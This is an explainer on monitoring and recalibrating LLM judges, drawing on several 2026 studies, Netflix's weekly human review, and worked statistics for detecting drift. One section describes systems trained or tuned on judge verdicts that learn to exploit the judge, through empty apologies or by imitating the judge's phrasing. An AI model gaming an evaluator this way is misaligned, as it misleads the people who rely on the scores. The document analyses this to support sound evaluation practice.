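A provider may also change a model without announcing it. If scores then fall, the company can't tell whether the chatbot or the judge caused the drop. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two causes by mixing items from a fixed, human-labelled set into the normal stream for the judge to rescore. Because these items stay the same, only a change in the judge can move their scores.

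Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items, and one rescored for every five items in the stream, the method detected the swap in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 fixed items, and one rescored for every 20 in the stream, it detected only 7% of swaps.

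If the company repeats an ordinary significance test after every rescored item, each test is another chance for a false alarm. Doing this gave a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed. Li instead treats each rescored item as a bet that the judge has changed. The running stake starts at 1. If nothing has changed, it has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often the company checks.

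### When the chatbot or its users change

A judge that stays the same can also become less accurate when the models it judges change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues made nine judges by giving three models extra training in judging, with three training methods for each. The training used answers from older, weaker models. Each test gave the judge a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. On maths problems, all nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

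When trained on the newer answers instead, eight of the nine judges did better on those than on the older ones, so the main reason doesn't seem to be that newer answers are harder to judge. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on older answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A team that trains its own judge should therefore refresh the training data when it starts evaluating a much stronger system.

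New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on questions that weren't in a judge's training data, although one judge was slightly more accurate on them. The judges were small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to a current frontier model that works from a prompt alone.

A judge's prompt can also go out of date when the data changes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned a judge's prompt on a stream of shopping conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. In one set of streams, two versions of a method that rewrites the rubric had cut GPT-5.4 nano's average error by 54% and 58% before the change. Immediately afterward, the tuned prompts did 8% and 12% worse than the original prompt. After further tuning, they ended 32% and 25% better than the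 original.

The team also tried retuning the judge whenever recent errors passed a limit, instead of on a fixed schedule. With a strict limit and a window of 20 conversations, the average error on a scale from 1 to 5 was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. With a looser limit and a window of 50, it was 0.56. Reacting quickly helped, but the experiment supplied human scores for every conversation immediately, and a company that scores only a weekly sample can't do that.

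### When developers tune a system on the judge's verdicts

Suppose the judge wrongly passes replies that apologise at length without addressing the user's problem. If 2% of the chatbot's replies are like this, the flaw lowers the judge's raw agreement by only 2 points. The company then trains the chatbot to pass more often. Long apologies may be easier to learn than solving the problem, and the judge passes both. If empty apologies rise to 30% of replies, the same flaw adds 30 points to the reported pass rate.

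More generally, a judge's score is the true quality plus an error, so selecting for high scores favours both better answers and errors that raise the score. Suppose the company generates several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, only half of the gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. Quality still rises in that case, but it can fall when the features that raise the score make the answer worse, as when apologies replace useful help. This tends to happen later in training, after the easy improvements in quality have been made.

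*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained on rubric scores. It tracked the score from the kind of judge used in training and a separate "gold" score that stands for true quality. On medical questions, both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the first score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

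Tuning doesn't always go this badly. In *Safety as a Constraint*, Fagnan (2026) trained a model to explain recommendations at a large video streaming service, using judges' verdicts on three criteria. The share of explanations that passed all three rose from 64.9% to 95.6% under those judges and from 67.7% to 93.1% under an independent judge that wasn't used in training. The second gain is about five-sixths as large as the first, which is good evidence of real improvement, though the independent judge may share a weakness with the others.

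Selecting outputs or rewriting a prompt to raise the judge's score can cause the same problem as training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Wahi on 47 contract-analysis cases, where exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from 68.1% to 100%. One trick was to imitate the judge's phrasing.

### Netflix's weekly check

On 14 October 2026, Netflix described on its technology blog how it maintains the judges that check its recommendation explanations, which are short messages linking a recommended title to something the member has watched. During the company's experiments, a model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. The judge sends failed explanations back with a reason, and the system drops any that still fail after three retries.

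*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Netflix paper, gives the details. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and their majority label is the reference. The sample always includes explanations that passed at once, that passed after revision, and that never passed, with extra weight on newer titles. Including the revised ones is particularly useful because rewriting an explanation until the judge accepts it is a mild form of tuning on the judge's verdicts.

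Netflix tracks how many bad explanations the judge rejects, how many good ones it passes, and how often it rejects a bad one for the same reason as people. On each measure, the judge must score no lower than

average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

If it falls below this limit, a model rewrites the rubric using the cases where the judge and the raters disagreed, including those where both rejected an explanation for different reasons. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

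The limit allows for weeks when the sample is hard for people too, but with three raters it can move a lot by chance. Scores of 94%, 92% and 84% one week give a limit of about 79%, while scores of 91%, 90% and 89% another week give 88%. A judge at 85% would pass in the first week and fail in the second, although the raters averaged 90% in both. The company could avoid this by estimating the spread between raters over many weeks.

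The weekly review also found problems that the agreement measures missed. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". When a pattern like this recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

**Results.** FORSMILE notes that the blog post calls the effects on viewing statistically significant but doesn't give their size. The paper reports that in a five-week test on tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which someone played something by 0.3%, both in relative terms. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test doesn't show whether the judge improved them. The judge's agreement also stayed above the limit in every weekly sample, so Netflix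 has yet to test its retuning process on a real drop.

### What 300 labels a week can detect

Suppose the company copies the weekly sample and knows from earlier work that its judge agrees with people 90% of the time. With 300 random conversations, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 1.7 points,

so a drop to 85% is nearly three standard errors. If the 90% itself came from a single sample of 300, the drop would be less than two standard errors of the difference, so the starting figure needs a larger sample.

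If the rate dropped to 85%, an alarm set two standard errors below 90% would go off in about three weeks out of four. If nothing had changed, it would still have about a 70% chance of going off at least once a year. Requiring two low weeks in a row cuts that chance to about 3%, but the company would then take three weeks on average to notice the drop.

Tracking how often the judge catches failures is much harder. If 5% of conversations contain a factual error, a typical week's sample has only 15 errors. With a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 10 points, so the judge could start missing 40% of errors instead of 20% and the week's result might still look like chance variation. Pooling 13 weeks gives about 195 errors and a standard error of 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop to 70%, but it is slow. Even a year of these samples would contain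 only about 16 of the rare serious failures, so the company would still need to search the unflagged conversations separately.

### A schedule for rechecking

At five minutes each, 300 conversations take 25 hours a week to read once. A reasonable routine for the company would be:

| When | What to check | When to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every batch | The spread of the judge's labels, and its labels on some of the 200 fixed conversations | One label suddenly dominates, or the gap to the human labels moves |
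| Every week | 300 new random conversations, with human labels on each criterion | Agreement on a criterion is too low two weeks in a row |
| Every quarter | Sensitivity and specificity on each criterion, from the pooled weekly labels, with separate figures for large topics and languages | The judge no longer meets the requirement for its use |

Some changes call for a full revalidation without waiting for an alarm. The company should label a new sample and check every affected criterion again when:

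- the judge's model, prompt or settings change
- the chatbot moves to a new underlying model
- the product opens to a new language or group of users
- the company revises a criterion
- developers have used the judge's verdicts to train the chatbot or choose its replies.

After revising a criterion, people also have to relabel the fixed set. Otherwise the judge will seem to get worse as it follows the new definition.

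With every result, the company should record the judge's exact model version, full prompt and settings, and any documents it received. It should also record the chatbot version, the wording of the criterion, the sample's date and selection method, and each human and judge label. A dated model name is better than a general one, but Zhang and Yang caution that it doesn't guarantee the provider has left the model unchanged, so the company still needs the fixed set.

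To keep old and new results comparable, the company should run both judges on the same conversations before the provider retires the old one. Suppose the old judge reported an error rate of 14% last month, and the new judge reports 11% this month. On 2,000 random conversations from this month, the old judge flags 13% and the new one flags 11%. About two points of the three-point drop therefore come from changing the judge, and about one comes from the chatbot or its users. If the judges disagree on 120 of the 2,000 conversations, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 1.1 points.

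People need to read only those 120 conversations to find out which judge is better, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on all the others. If people side with the new judge on 80 and the old one on 40, the new judge's raw agreement with people is 2 points higher. The company can't tell from those 120 labels how often either judge is right overall, so it still needs a random labelled sample to correct the new judge's error rate.
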